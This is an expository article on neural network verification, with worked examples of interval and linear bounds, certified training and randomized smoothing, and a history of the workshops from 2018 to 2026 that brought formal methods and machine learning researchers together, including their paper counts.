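# Workshops joining formal methods and machine learning researchers in neural network verification

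## Neural network verification and the two communities that work on it

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained neural network behaves as required on every input in a given set, or to find an input in that set on which it doesn't. Testing cannot provide such a proof. A network that takes real-valued sensor readings, for example, has for practical purposes endlessly many possible inputs, so it could pass a million tests and still fail on an input that wasn't tested.

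Researchers from formal methods and machine learning built most of the field of neural network verification. Formal methods is the study of how to prove properties of programs, hardware and systems by logic and automated reasoning. The two groups mostly publish at different conferences and differ over what the problem is. Since 2018, organisers have run small meetings to bring them together, including FoMLAS and its successor SAIV, held alongside formal methods conferences, and WFVML, held at a machine learning conference.

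### What a verifier takes in and returns

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) states the problem as an implication: if the input belongs to a set X, then the output belongs to a set Y. A verifier takes the network, X and Y, and answers "holds" if the implication is true for every input, "violated" if it is false for some input, or "unknown" if it could not decide. A "violated" answer usually comes with a counterexample, an input that anyone can run through the network to check.

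A very small network shows how all three come about. It has two inputs and two hidden units of the type called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so that ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The network computes

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(−x1 − x2).

Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the property to prove is that f never exceeds 3.

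The approach that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Both x1 + x2 and −x1 − x2 lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 2, and the total is at most 4. Since 4 is more than 3, the verifier returns "unknown". No input produces 4. The bound is loose because the calculation treats the two ReLUs as independent, when they are never positive at the same time.

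The next step is to split the problem on the sign of x1 + x2. If the sum is zero or more, the second ReLU outputs 0 and the first outputs x1 + x2, which is at most 2. If the sum is negative, the first ReLU outputs 0 and the second outputs at most 2. The two cases cover every input, so f never exceeds 2 and the property holds. If the property were instead that f never exceeds 1.5, the same split would lead to a counterexample, since the inputs (1, 1) give 2.

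Interval arithmetic is fast but *incomplete*, meaning that it sometimes cannot decide whether a property holds. Splitting until every case is settled gives a *complete* method, which always reaches an answer given enough time. Both kinds are normally *sound*, meaning that they never report that a property holds when it does not. The usual complete procedure is branch and bound, which *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes. It starts with bounds that are quick to compute. Where these cannot settle the question, it splits the problem in two by fixing one ReLU as positive in one half and negative in the other, then recomputes the bounds for each half. It repeats this until it reaches an answer or runs out of time.

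Verification often runs out of time. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs, and Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, so nobody knows an algorithm that avoids exponential time in the worst case. Real networks are usually easier to verify than the worst case. Johnson (2024), in *Neural Network Verification for Robustness of Malware Classifiers*, showed a very small network, with 49 ReLUs and some 560 trillion sign combinations, whose exact set of outputs over a bounded set of inputs is made up of only 1,250 pieces. The general-purpose solvers inside many complete methods may also contain shortcuts that break soundness, as *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out.

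Some incomplete methods are tighter than interval arithmetic. One bounds each ReLU by a straight line. For z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 2)/2. Applying this to both units of the example and adding the results gives (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 + (−x1 − x2 + 2)/2. The inputs cancel and the bound is exactly 2, which proves the property without splitting. The example is a lucky case, because in larger networks the slack in the straight lines builds up from layer to layer. *SoK*, a survey by Li, Xie and Li (2020), describes the trade-off between scale and tightness as the main obstacle to verification.

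### Formal methods: proofs about the network as it stands

The formal methods community's main conference is the International Conference on Computer Aided Verification (CAV), which covers the computer-aided formal analysis of hardware and software, with an emphasis on practical tools. Its other conferences include TACAS and FMCAD. Researchers in this community typically take a system someone else has built, such as a chip design or a program, and try to prove properties of it or find a bug. For them, a false proof is the worst thing a tool can produce. When they turned to neural networks, they kept this approach, taking the network as given and trying to establish what is true of it.

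Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues presented at CAV in 2017, is the usual landmark. It is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all be true at once. To verify a network, one writes constraints for the network's arithmetic, the allowed inputs and the *opposite* of the desired property. If the constraints have no solution, the property holds; a solution is a counterexample. The standard simplex algorithm for linear constraints cannot handle ReLUs, so Reluplex extends it to let the search break the ReLU rule temporarily and repair it along the way. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only when the repairs do not work.

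They tried it on 45 networks from an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, while earlier dedicated tools had handled only a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. They proved, among other properties, that the network always reports no conflict if the other aircraft is far enough away.

*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016), an invited paper at the same CAV, presents a method for checking whether an image classifier predicts the same class throughout a region around one picture. The method divides the region into finite steps and searches it exhaustively, layer by layer, with an SMT solver. Sustained work on neural network verification at the conference dates from that year, although Huang and colleagues cite a precursor from CAV 2010.

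### Machine learning: networks trained so that proofs succeed

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at three large conferences: NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). They took up verification because of adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a network misclassifies them. By 2017 attackers were regularly breaking new defences. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, remark that attackers had broken many of the defences in the latest ICLR papers before the reviews were finished.

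One way out of the race is *certified robustness*, a proof that a network's prediction does not change under any perturbation of an input up to a stated size. This is a verification problem in which X is the set of all slightly altered versions of a picture and Y is the set of outputs that favour the correct class. Wong and Kolter wanted to train networks for certified robustness as well as check existing ones. They argued that exact solvers looked prohibitively hard to scale even to medium-sized networks and required too much computation to run during training. Instead, they used the straight-line bound on ReLUs described above, showed that one modified backward pass through the network yields a guaranteed bound on the worst-case error, and trained the network to make that bound small. Their paper, published at ICML in 2018, reported a network with a provable error below 5.8% on MNIST, a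 standard set of handwritten digits, against any attack that changes each pixel by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A concurrent method by other machine learning researchers, which worked only for two-layer networks, guaranteed an error bound of 35%.

This is *certified training*, and the toy network shows why it works. Interval arithmetic failed there because it gave a bound of 4. One can change the network instead of looking for a better verifier. Multiplying the second ReLU by 0.4 lowers the interval bound to 2 + 0.8 = 2.8, which proves the property, but the network then computes a different function.

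Real networks show the same kind of tradeoff. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) compared two networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, allowing each pixel to change by 2/255. The first had gone through ordinary adversarial training, which means training on attacked images. It classified 88% of clean images correctly and 73% under a strong battery of attacks, but a complete verifier with up to ten minutes per image could certify only six of 500 sampled images (1.2%). The second, trained with certified methods, classified 82% of clean images correctly and 71% under attack, and 64% could be certified. For most images, then, the attacks did not fool the first network, but the verifier could not prove it robust, the same "unknown" result as in the toy example.

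Researchers who came from verification would be surprised that interval arithmetic is the best bound to train with, since it is the loosest and failed on a network with two hidden units. De Palma attributes its success in training to the relative smoothness and continuity of interval bounds, which make them easier to optimise. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned the leading methods across the whole range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy and found that recent progress was smaller than the original papers had suggested.

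The two communities shared a mathematical problem, but formal methods researchers kept the network and improved the proof, while machine learning researchers were free to change the network until an easy proof succeeded. The techniques have since mixed. Kaulen and colleagues describe the standard practice in certified training as using bounds that take little compute during training, then measuring the result with a complete verifier. One leading verifier builds its ReLU splits into the bound calculation, so a graphics processor can handle thousands of cases at once. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) lists a benchmark network with 138 million parameters, although some of its test cases let only a single pixel vary.

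The two communities have mixed less in where they publish. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) still follows the old pattern, citing CAV and TACAS papers on Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, and NeurIPS papers on bound-propagation verifiers. Results also appear in other fields' venues, and the organisers of a 2019 symposium of the AAAI (Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence) complained that they were spread across formal verification, security and privacy, systems, and AI.

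### Conferences, workshops and symposia

Computer science treats conference papers as finished publications, which is unusual among the sciences. Authors submit full papers by a deadline, and a programme committee of researchers, recruited by the organisers for that year, reviews them and chooses which to accept. Accepted papers appear in published proceedings, and other researchers cite them and hiring committees count them as publications. The proceedings volume *Computer Aided Verification* (2026) contains 54 full papers, 21 short papers on tools and 6 industrial reports, about one in four of the 319 submissions.

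A workshop is smaller and narrower than a conference and typically runs for a day or two. Most are co-located with a larger conference and share its registration and venue, so they draw largely on people who were coming anyway. A programme committee may still review the submissions, but acceptance often does not count as publication. *Scope and Motivation*, the call for a 2026 formal methods workshop, rules out formal proceedings and welcomes work already presented elsewhere. The *Call for Papers* for VerifAI, a machine learning workshop at ICLR, also admits recently published papers and puts every accepted paper in a poster session.

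Presentation-only papers suit a workshop that joins two communities, because a machine learning researcher can show a NeurIPS paper to a formal methods audience and lose nothing by it. These papers never enter the workshop's proceedings, so a count of proceedings papers will miss them.

"Symposium" has the least fixed meaning of the three words. The 2019 AAAI symposium reviewed new work to conference standards, looked lightly at papers already published elsewhere, and planned only informal proceedings. SAIV is also called a symposium, but it publishes a refereed book. The 2026 volume, *AI Verification*, contains 17 full papers and 4 competition contributions from 34 submissions, according to its publisher. It is about a quarter the size of CAV's.

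### How to tell whether the communities came together

If the workshops joined the two communities, the effects should be visible elsewhere. One can check whether both sides came to use the same benchmarks and file formats, such as VNN-LIB, a common format for writing down properties, whether researchers from the two communities wrote papers together, and whether groups on one side hired people trained on the other.

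Counting joint papers and hires across the two communities requires deciding which community each researcher belongs to. A workable rule assigns each researcher a home community, where he or she had mostly published before the event under discussion. If later papers counted, a logician who went to a workshop, took up certified training and published at ICML for the next five years would look like a machine learning researcher, and the move between communities would not be counted. The rule does not cover doctoral students who had published nothing before their first workshop.

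Classifying researchers by where they publish works worst for people from control, robotics and security. Taylor Johnson leads the group behind a verifier called NNV. Of the eleven papers that his 2024 slides list for the tool, five appeared at CAV, two in an IEEE journal on neural networks, and others at an embedded software conference and in an aerospace journal. By venue, he would count as a formal methods researcher, which is defensible but leaves out much of what he does. The Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University lists *NeuralVerification.jl* (Liu, Arnon and colleagues, 2019), a paper on a software package for verifying networks that was presented at an ICLR workshop. By venue it is a machine learning paper, but its co-author Mykel Kochenderfer works on aircraft collision avoidance and also co-wrote Reluplex.

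Reluplex was therefore already a cross-community paper a year before the first workshop, though the communities it joined were formal methods and aerospace. Treating control, robotics and security as a third group keeps such papers out of the count of links between formal methods and machine learning, and it also makes the field of 2017 look more cleanly divided than it was.

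## Organisers' records of the workshops at formal methods conferences

The series of meetings that became the Symposium on AI Verification (SAIV) began in 2018, a year after Reluplex. By July 2026 it had included fifteen events under five names. One event was held under an AI society, and the rest were attached to formal methods or logic conferences.

Most of the evidence about these workshops comes from their organisers, in calls for papers, programmes and prefaces to proceedings. These documents are good evidence of what the organisers wanted and how they planned the day. They are weaker evidence of what happened, because organisers issue calls months before the meeting and write prefaces partly to thank people.

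### A workshop in Thessaloniki and a summit in Oxford

The Workshop on Formal Methods for ML-Enabled Autonomous Systems (FoMLAS) first met in Thessaloniki in April 2018, attached to ETAPS, a yearly group of European software conferences that includes TACAS. Its founders, Chih-Hong Cheng and Indranil Saha, had self-driving cars in mind. In their call for papers, they pointed out that these cars' software had shifted to deep learning, which made it hard to explain or predict a car's behaviour, or to decide who was to blame after a crash. They accepted only unpublished work, promised at least three referees for each paper and planned formal proceedings. They also encouraged authors to connect these problems with existing research in logic and games, fields familiar to formal methods researchers, but did not address machine learning researchers in particular.

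Another workshop at the same conference did try to attract them. The published ETAPS schedule lists FoMLAS and Learning in Verification (LiVe) on the same Friday, 20 April, so anyone interested in both had to choose between them. LiVe's organiser, Jan Kretinsky, wanted verification researchers who used learning methods to meet machine learning researchers interested in verification. He was interested in using learning to speed up the checking of ordinary systems, the reverse of Cheng and Saha's subject.

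Three months later, on 13 July 2018, the Federated Logic Conference (FLoC) in Oxford included a one-day Summit on Machine Learning Meets Formal Methods. FLoC is a periodic joint meeting of logic and verification conferences, which included CAV that year. Vardi (2018), the conference's general chair, wrote in *FLoC 2018* that speakers from universities, NVIDIA, Google, DeepMind and Microsoft would discuss the benefits and risks of machine learning. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, sponsored the summit.

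FLoC's *SOMLMFM Program* lists twelve talks and a closing panel, all in one lecture theatre, and no submitted papers. The one-day summit was mostly about AI in general, for an audience of logicians. Going by the titles, two of the twelve talks were about proving properties of neural networks, and one of them presented AI2, a verifier that passes whole sets of inputs through a network, much as interval arithmetic does. A third talk covered safe reinforcement learning by formal methods. The others covered AI ethics, explanations, theorem proving with deep learning and generating programs from examples.

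The size of that audience is unknown. Registering for one FLoC workshop gave access to every other workshop that day, and more than a dozen other events ran on 13 July, so even a complete list of registrations would not show who attended the summit.

### The AAAI symposium and its sequel at CAV

The organisers of a meeting outside the formal methods conferences stated the aim of joining the communities most plainly. The meeting, Verification of Neural Networks (VNN19), was one of nine small symposia that AAAI held at Stanford University from 25 to 27 March 2019, as part of a spring series separate from its large annual conference. The organisers had complained that results were scattered over several fields. In the call on AAAI's programme they gave this as a reason for holding the symposium, which they hoped would help to "bridge these interdisciplinary divides". AAAI is an AI society, but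 the cochairs were Clark Barrett of Stanford, a co-author of Reluplex, and Alessio Lomuscio of Imperial College London.

Barrett and Lomuscio wrote up the meeting in *Reports of the AAAI 2019 Spring Symposium Series* (Baldini, Barrett and colleagues, 2019), a joint article on all nine symposia. Much of the programme dealt with particular tools, including Marabou. Several of these used mixed integer linear programming, which represents each ReLU's choice between its two cases as a variable that must be 0 or 1 and passes the whole problem to a standard optimiser. Other talks looked at closed-loop systems, in which a network's output changes its own later inputs, as when a controller steers a car and then sees the road from a new position. Proving something about the network alone is not enough for these systems, because the property of interest belongs to the whole system.

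The two communities had most to offer each other on robustness. A formal proof requires a specification, a precise statement of what the system should do, and nobody can write one for "this picture shows a cat". Robustness can be specified without defining a cat. Barrett and Lomuscio reported that speakers stressed this advantage, and that machine learning researchers generally had been strongly interested in robustness. So machine learning researchers had given formal methods researchers a property to prove. In the last session, the participants started an effort to collect benchmarks in a standard format.

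The article is better evidence than a call for papers because it was published after the event, but it does not give the number of participants or papers at VNN19. In the same article, the chairs of another symposium, on combining machine learning with knowledge engineering, reported more than 70 participants and 28 papers.

The next workshop, VNN20, took place at CAV in July 2020, online because of the pandemic. Its organisers, Taylor Johnson and Changliu Liu, reused much of the VNN19 text on the website of VNN20 (2020), including the complaint about scattered results. They left out the sentence about bridging divides, perhaps only because it mentioned AAAI. Speakers recorded their talks in advance, and the live part was to last about two hours, with questions to the speakers and a discussion of the new competition and file format for verifiers. This left very little time for researchers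 from the two fields to get to know one another.

CAV 2020 also hosted FoMLAS, a workshop on a closely related subject, in the same week. Johnson and Liu explained that VNN20 was mainly about neural network verification, and FoMLAS about machine learning components in autonomous systems more broadly. In practice the difference was small, since both programmes set aside time for VNN-LIB. After 2020 the VNN name continued mainly in the competition, VNN-COMP.

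### FoMLAS at CAV, 2019 to 2023

FoMLAS had moved to CAV in 2019, when Guy Katz, the lead author of Reluplex, and Nina Narodytska of VMware Research took over as chairs. Amir, Isac and colleagues (2023) wrote in *FoMLAS2023* that the workshop had met alongside CAV every year since 2018. The ETAPS schedule contradicts this for the first year, and Vardi's long list of workshops at FLoC, where CAV met in 2018, does not include FoMLAS.

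The new chairs made the workshop much less formal. Cheng and Saha had asked for unpublished papers only, but Katz (2019), in *CFP*, the call for papers for New York, invited original research, extended abstracts of work in progress, and presentation-only papers recently published or submitted elsewhere. The informal proceedings were a set of papers put online on the day. The idea of accepting published papers probably came from VNN19, which had also allowed them. Its deadline was five months before Katz's call, and seven of its eight organisers served on the FoMLAS committee in 2019.

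In *CFP*, Katz (2020) kept the same three categories and added the session on VNN-LIB. The date of that year's workshop is uncertain, as CAV (2020) listed it for 19 July, while Katz and the organisers of VNN20 gave 20 July. The page for the 2021 workshop, *4th Workshop on Formal Methods for ML-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by Albarghouthi, Katz and Narodytska, has recordings of the talks, which let people who had not registered for CAV watch them.

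Throughout these years the organisers said, in almost the same words as Cheng and Saha in 2018, that the workshop's goal was to discuss how formal methods could make systems with machine learning parts more predictable, explainable and accountable. The 2023 editors came closest to a goal about people rather than systems when they called FoMLAS a forum for work "on the intersection of machine learning and formal methods". It would be unfair to judge FoMLAS a failure for not joining the two communities, since its organisers had not said that they would.

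The first paper counts are from 2022, when FoMLAS expanded to two days in Haifa. Isac, Ivanov and colleagues (2022) reported in *Software Verification and Formal Methods for ML-Enabled Autonomous Systems* that the committee had accepted every submission. Authors presented 17 papers, eight of which appear in the published volume. The volume has eleven chapters because it also includes three papers from a separate workshop on numerical software.

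The nine papers left out of the book included substantial work. One, in the list of abstracts by Narodytska, Isac and Katz, bounds a network's outputs by semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation that can give tighter bounds than straight lines. On networks of about 10,000 units, this method raised the share of cases that could be certified from 0% to 82%. Another paper added proof production to the verifier Marabou. Users can check a counterexample themselves, but when a verifier reports that none exists, they have to trust the program. With the addition, Marabou produces a certificate that a simpler program can check, and it did so in almost all the cases tried on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. A third paper described the verification of neural networks that schedule jobs on computer clusters.

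Amir and colleagues reported that the 2023 workshop in Paris accepted 14 papers, but did not give the number of submissions. The proceedings contain six of those papers and an overview of a tutorial.

### WOLVERINE: round tables in place of papers

Four other formal methods researchers, Anna Lukina, Guy Avni, Mirco Giacobbe and Christian Schilling, started the Workshop on Open Problems in Learning and Verification of Neural Networks (WOLVERINE) in October 2021. It was part of the verification conference ATVA, and was online and free, with no call for papers. In their invitation, the organisers welcomed researchers from formal methods, machine learning and the overlap between them, and hoped "to spark new interdisciplinary collaborations".

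The workshop lasted four hours. A keynote filled the first hour, and five invited speakers gave talks of ten to fifteen minutes in the second. In the third, each of these speakers hosted a virtual table on a subject they chose, where participants discussed open problems and how they might approach them. The fourth was a poster session for both published and unfinished work.

Small-table discussions are a more promising way to bring strangers together than a day of talks. A machine learning researcher who doesn't know the notation can sit through eight talks without speaking to anyone, but that is harder at a table of perhaps ten people working on an unsolved problem. The results are difficult to measure, though, because if two people met at a WOLVERINE table and wrote a paper a year later, the organisers would have no record of the connection.

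The subjects also went beyond neural network verification. The 2021 tables covered safe reinforcement learning, explainable AI, robustness, fairness, and methods that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. Of these, only robustness is a standard verification problem.

WOLVERINE's second edition met in person at FLoC in August 2022, with three tables instead of five, and its organisers now had to charge between $80 and $140. The third met with CAV in Paris. Its invitation gives the date as Monday 17 July 2023, which was also the first day of FoMLAS, so two small workshops on the same subject at the same conference were competing for the same people. That must have strengthened the case for a merger, though the organisers did not give it as their reason.

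### The merger into SAIV, and why 2026 was both ninth and third

The two workshops merged within a year. In a call that Katz posted on 18 March 2024, the organisers announced the Symposium on AI Verification (SAIV) as a continuation of FoMLAS and WOLVERINE. It met in Montreal in July, again alongside CAV. SAIV's submission page lists seven chairs: all four founders of WOLVERINE, Katz and Narodytska from FoMLAS, and Johnson, who had run VNN20 with Liu. Since then only WOLVERINE's founders have chaired it, Giacobbe and Lukina in 2025 and Avni and Schilling in 2026. Unlike WOLVERINE, which had no papers, SAIV has a refereed book.

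SAIV took its refereed papers and two-day length from FoMLAS and its discussions from WOLVERINE. Giacobbe and Lukina (2026) reported in their *Preface* that in Zagreb in 2025, six invited talks led into round tables and participants showed more than 20 posters.

The stated goal also changed. The FoMLAS organisers had written about systems, whereas the 2025 call, *CfP—The 8th International Symposium on AI Verification* (DMANET mailing list, 2025), begins with the aim of bringing together researchers from formal methods and artificial intelligence. The symposium now welcomes both work on proving things about AI systems and work that uses AI to help with proofs about anything else.

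SAIV's papers are a poor measure of activity in neural network verification. In dblp's contents list for the *1st International Symposium on AI Verification 2024*, the first paper uses learning to help solve logical constraints and the second is about errors in a popular method of explaining a model's predictions, so neither is about proving properties of a network.

The organisers called the Lisbon meeting of July 2026 the ninth symposium, but Springer's description of the proceedings, *AI Verification*, lists it as the third. The organisers count six FoMLAS workshops, the first held in 2018, and three SAIV symposia. Springer counts only the meetings called SAIV, which started in 2024. Both counts appear in the 2025 volume, which is the "Second International Symposium" on the title page and the "8th" in Giacobbe and Lukina's preface.

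Neither count includes VNN19, VNN20 or WOLVERINE's three editions, although WOLVERINE was one of the two workshops that merged. Taken literally, "ninth" implies six earlier SAIV volumes that do not exist.

### Papers in and papers out

The table sets out all fifteen events. A dash marks an unknown number.

| Event | Host | Date and place | Submitted | Accepted | In the proceedings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
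| FoMLAS 2018 | ETAPS | 20 April, Thessaloniki | – | – | – |
| Summit 2018 | FLoC | 13 July, Oxford | no papers | no papers | no papers |
| VNN19 | AAAI | 25–27 March 2019, Stanford | – | – | – |
| FoMLAS 2019 | CAV | 14 July, New York | – | – | – |
| FoMLAS 2020 | CAV | 19 or 20 July, online | – | – | – |
| VNN20 | CAV | 21 July 2020, online | – | – | – |
| FoMLAS 2021 | CAV | 2021 | – | – | – |
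| WOLVERINE 2021 | ATVA | 18 October, online | no papers | no papers | no papers |
| FoMLAS 2022 | CAV | 31 July–1 August, Haifa | 17 | 17 | 8 |
| WOLVERINE 2022 | FLoC | 11 August, Haifa | no papers | no papers | no papers |
| FoMLAS 2023 | CAV | 17–18 July, Paris | – | 14 | 6, plus a tutorial |
| WOLVERINE 2023 | CAV | 17 July, Paris | no papers | no papers | no papers |
| SAIV 2024 | CAV | 22–23 July, Montreal | – | – | – |
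| SAIV 2025 | CAV | 21–22 July, Zagreb | 28 | 13 | 13, plus 4 competition papers |
| SAIV 2026 | FLoC | 24–25 July, Lisbon | 34 | 17 | 17, plus 4 competition papers |

The records have gaps from 2018 to 2021 because most of the surviving documents from those years are calls for submissions, which went out before anyone had submitted anything.

The numbers of accepted papers, 17 in 2022, 14 in 2023 and 13 in 2025, cover different things, so they are not evidence that the meetings stagnated. The FoMLAS figures include everything on the programme. For 2025, Giacobbe and Lukina reported 13 acceptances from 28 submissions of original papers, extended abstracts and case studies. Presentation-only papers were a separate category, and Giacobbe and Lukina did not say how many there were.

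The proceedings column is more consistent, and its count rose from 8 and 6 papers to 13 in 2025 and 17 in 2026. Some of the growth comes from what the editors chose to print. The 2025 papers were eight regular papers, a case study and four extended abstracts, so there were as many regular papers as in the whole 2022 FoMLAS book. The 2026 figure looks like a real increase, since the publisher describes all 17 as full papers and the organisers had dropped extended abstracts.

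Selection has become much stricter. FoMLAS rejected no submissions in 2022, while SAIV accepted 46% in 2025 and 50% in 2026. The 2026 rate would be 62% if the 34 submissions included the four competition papers, which the publisher's wording allows. But the competition's organisers collected those papers through a separate call, so 50% is more likely.

Authors gain more from publishing in a proceedings volume when half the submissions are rejected than when all are accepted. They gain most if their field values Springer's proceedings series, which many formal methods conferences use. Machine learning researchers would normally send a strong result elsewhere, so SAIV's stricter selection mainly raises its standing with the community that already attends.

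None of the organisers' documents contains a head count. The closest figure is the number of posters in 2025, but one person can bring two posters or none. A head count would be of little use anyway without a breakdown by field, which the organisers would have had to ask attendees for. Sharing registration with a larger conference makes attendance even harder to interpret, because a CAV regular who drops in for an hour is recorded the same way as a machine learning researcher who travelled from overseas for the workshop.

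### Which researchers the rules suit

The organisers' main device for attracting machine learning researchers is the presentation-only paper, and their explanation of it has changed. In 2019 Katz described it as a way for people at the workshop to hear about important developments they might have missed. The organisers of SAIV 2026 wrote in their call, DMANET's *2nd CfP* (2026), that they wanted to integrate researchers from AI and formal methods, that papers from these areas were "dispersed across many conferences", and that a visit to SAIV should give a wide picture of the latest research. Scattered results were already a complaint at VNN19 seven years earlier, and presentation-only papers are a practical response.

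Although this arrangement means machine learning researchers do not have to choose between SAIV and NeurIPS, they still have to spend time and money on the trip, and they gain no publication from it. A student short of travel money, or a professor choosing among July meetings, might reasonably skip it. A formal methods researcher already at CAV can give the same talk with little extra time or money.

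The rules do not reserve the presentation-only category for machine learning researchers, and there is some evidence that others used it. Only one of the 17 abstracts from FoMLAS 2022 includes an explicit statement that the work was in press elsewhere. That paper, on formally verified safety rules for automated driving, was to appear in *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Vehicles* and belongs with control and robotics in the three-way division of home communities. Other talks that year may also have been presentation-only, since the list marks extended abstracts but not published papers. One abstract is weak evidence, but the later records contain less. Because the organisers of SAIV do not count presentation-only papers, the people the category was meant to attract are the hardest to find in the records.

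The topic lists also favour the formal methods side. The lists for FoMLAS in 2019 and 2020 and for SAIV in 2024, 2025 and 2026 do not name certified training, the machine learning community's distinctive contribution. They do name solvers, specifications, testing, and the verification of hybrid systems, which mix software with physical processes. The lists were open-ended, however, and the committees accepted work on training. In 2022, for example, Natalia Ślusarz and colleagues presented a study of how to translate logical constraints into a loss function, the quantity that training aims to minimise, so that a network learns to satisfy a property before anyone tries to prove it.

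Where the organisers sent the calls may also have mattered. Copies survive in the archives of mailing lists for programming language theory and for discrete mathematics and algorithms, which logicians and theorists would read. The organisers may have written to machine learning lists too.

In 2026, when SAIV met at FLoC, the organisers added a separate FLoC track, open only to papers based on a submission to one of four conferences there: CAV, IJCAR, KR or SAT. IJCAR covers automated reasoning, and SAT covers solvers for logical formulas. The deadline for this track was 1 May, five weeks after the deadline for all other submissions.

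KR, the conference on knowledge representation and reasoning, is an AI conference, so the organisers could say that the track served both communities named in their aim. But its subject is how to represent knowledge in logical form and draw conclusions from it, and its authors have far more in common with CAV's than with people who train image classifiers. Artificial intelligence is broader than machine learning, so SAIV can bring formal methods together with AI without reaching much of machine learning.

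The track was probably added for convenience, since the authors would be in Lisbon anyway, but it gave logic and verification researchers a second deadline of their own. Papers submitted to ICML or NeurIPS had no matching track, so someone with a paper at ICML would have had to use the presentation-only rule.

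## Organisers' records of the workshops at machine learning conferences

The Workshop on Formal Verification of Machine Learning (WFVML), which covered neural network verification, ran for one day at ICML in both 2022 and 2023. Its organisers then planned a third edition at NeurIPS, but it is not on the list of workshops that NeurIPS accepted. Later machine learning workshops that cover verification are mainly about checking the output of language models.

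Most of the evidence is the abstract, organisers' names and schedule that the conferences put online for each workshop. The schedules are better evidence than the FoMLAS calls for papers because they list particular talks and posters. The abstracts are weaker because organisers write them partly to get the workshop accepted by the conference, and the 2023 abstract still contains the words "we propose".

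### WFVML at ICML, 2022 and 2023

The first WFVML met in Baltimore on 22 July 2022, according to the entry *Workshop on Formal Verification of Machine Learning 2022* (2022) in the database of Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. FoMLAS opened in Haifa nine days later. WFVML's nine organisers included Clark Barrett, a co-author of Reluplex, and Zico Kolter, who had written, with Eric Wong, one of the early papers on certified training. In their ICML abstract (2022), the organisers wrote that they wanted to bring together people from many disciplines and raise awareness of formal verification in the machine learning community. The FoMLAS organisers did not need to raise awareness, since they met among people who already valued formal proofs.

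The day lasted nine and a quarter hours. ICML lists six half-hour invited talks, six fifteen-minute contributed talks, two half-hour poster sessions and a 45-minute panel. This was a much more conventional format than WOLVERINE's, which included round tables. Judging by their titles, four of the six invited talks were about verifying neural networks, compared with two of the twelve talks at the 2018 summit in Oxford.

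Authors contributed 23 papers. The programme appears to contain more because the six contributed talks also had posters. The table lists the papers in order of title.

| Subject | Papers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Verification algorithms | 7 | better interval bounds, quantum computing, networks built from polynomials |
| Training networks that are easier to verify | 4 | interval bounds in training, a ReLU variant chosen for verification |
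| Randomized smoothing | 2 | better noise distributions, rounding errors |
| Control | 4 | feedback loops, aircraft collision avoidance, reinforcement learning |
| Other | 6 | privacy, fairness, poisoned training data, attacks on text, explanations, a benchmark |

Titles are a rough guide to topic, and a few papers could be categorised differently. For example, one on "implicit" networks covers both training and verification, and the table counts it under training. Under any reasonable sorting, though, the workshop covered more than algorithms. Certified training, which is missing from the topic lists of FoMLAS and SAIV, had a contributed talk and several posters.

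*Randomized smoothing*, another machine learning approach to certified robustness, adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on every noisy copy and returns the most common answer. The methods in the toy example instead bound what the network computes. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the winning class comes up with probability at least p, where p is more than one half, then no change to the input of Euclidean length less than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, that distance is about 0.5 × 2.33, or 1.16.

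The method only uses the network's outputs, so it works on networks far too large for branch and bound. Its guarantee applies to the noisy voting procedure, not to the original network. Users have to estimate p by sampling, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, and formal methods researchers might hesitate to call this a proof. Václav Voráček and Matthias Hein presented a poster on a typical formal methods concern, keeping smoothing sound in floating-point arithmetic, the rounded arithmetic that computers use.

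The control papers included one on the prototype collision-avoidance system that Katz and colleagues had used to test Reluplex. Katz and colleagues had examined its networks one at a time, whereas Stanley Bak and Dung Tran analysed the closed loop of network and aircraft. They worked backwards from unsafe states to find which earlier states could lead to them, and concluded in their title that the neural network compression of the early prototype "is Unsafe". Both results can be true, because a network with proven properties can still bring two aircraft too close together over a series of decisions.

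The six papers under "Other" broadened the idea of a guarantee. In data poisoning, for example, an attacker tampers with the training examples rather than the input. A common defence splits the training data into separate slices, trains a model on each and takes a vote. One poisoned example can then change only one model's vote. If the leading class is ahead by 21 votes, an attacker has to corrupt at least 11 slices to overturn the result. This is a proof about the training procedure, and it doesn't fit the form "if the input is in X, the output is in Y".

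The second WFVML met in Honolulu in July 2023, about ten days after that year's FoMLAS in Paris. ICML (2023) lists ten organisers. Five of them, including Kolter, had also served in 2022, but Barrett did not return. Two of the new organisers, Brendon Anderson and Somayeh Sojoudi, had presented a paper on smoothing at the first workshop.

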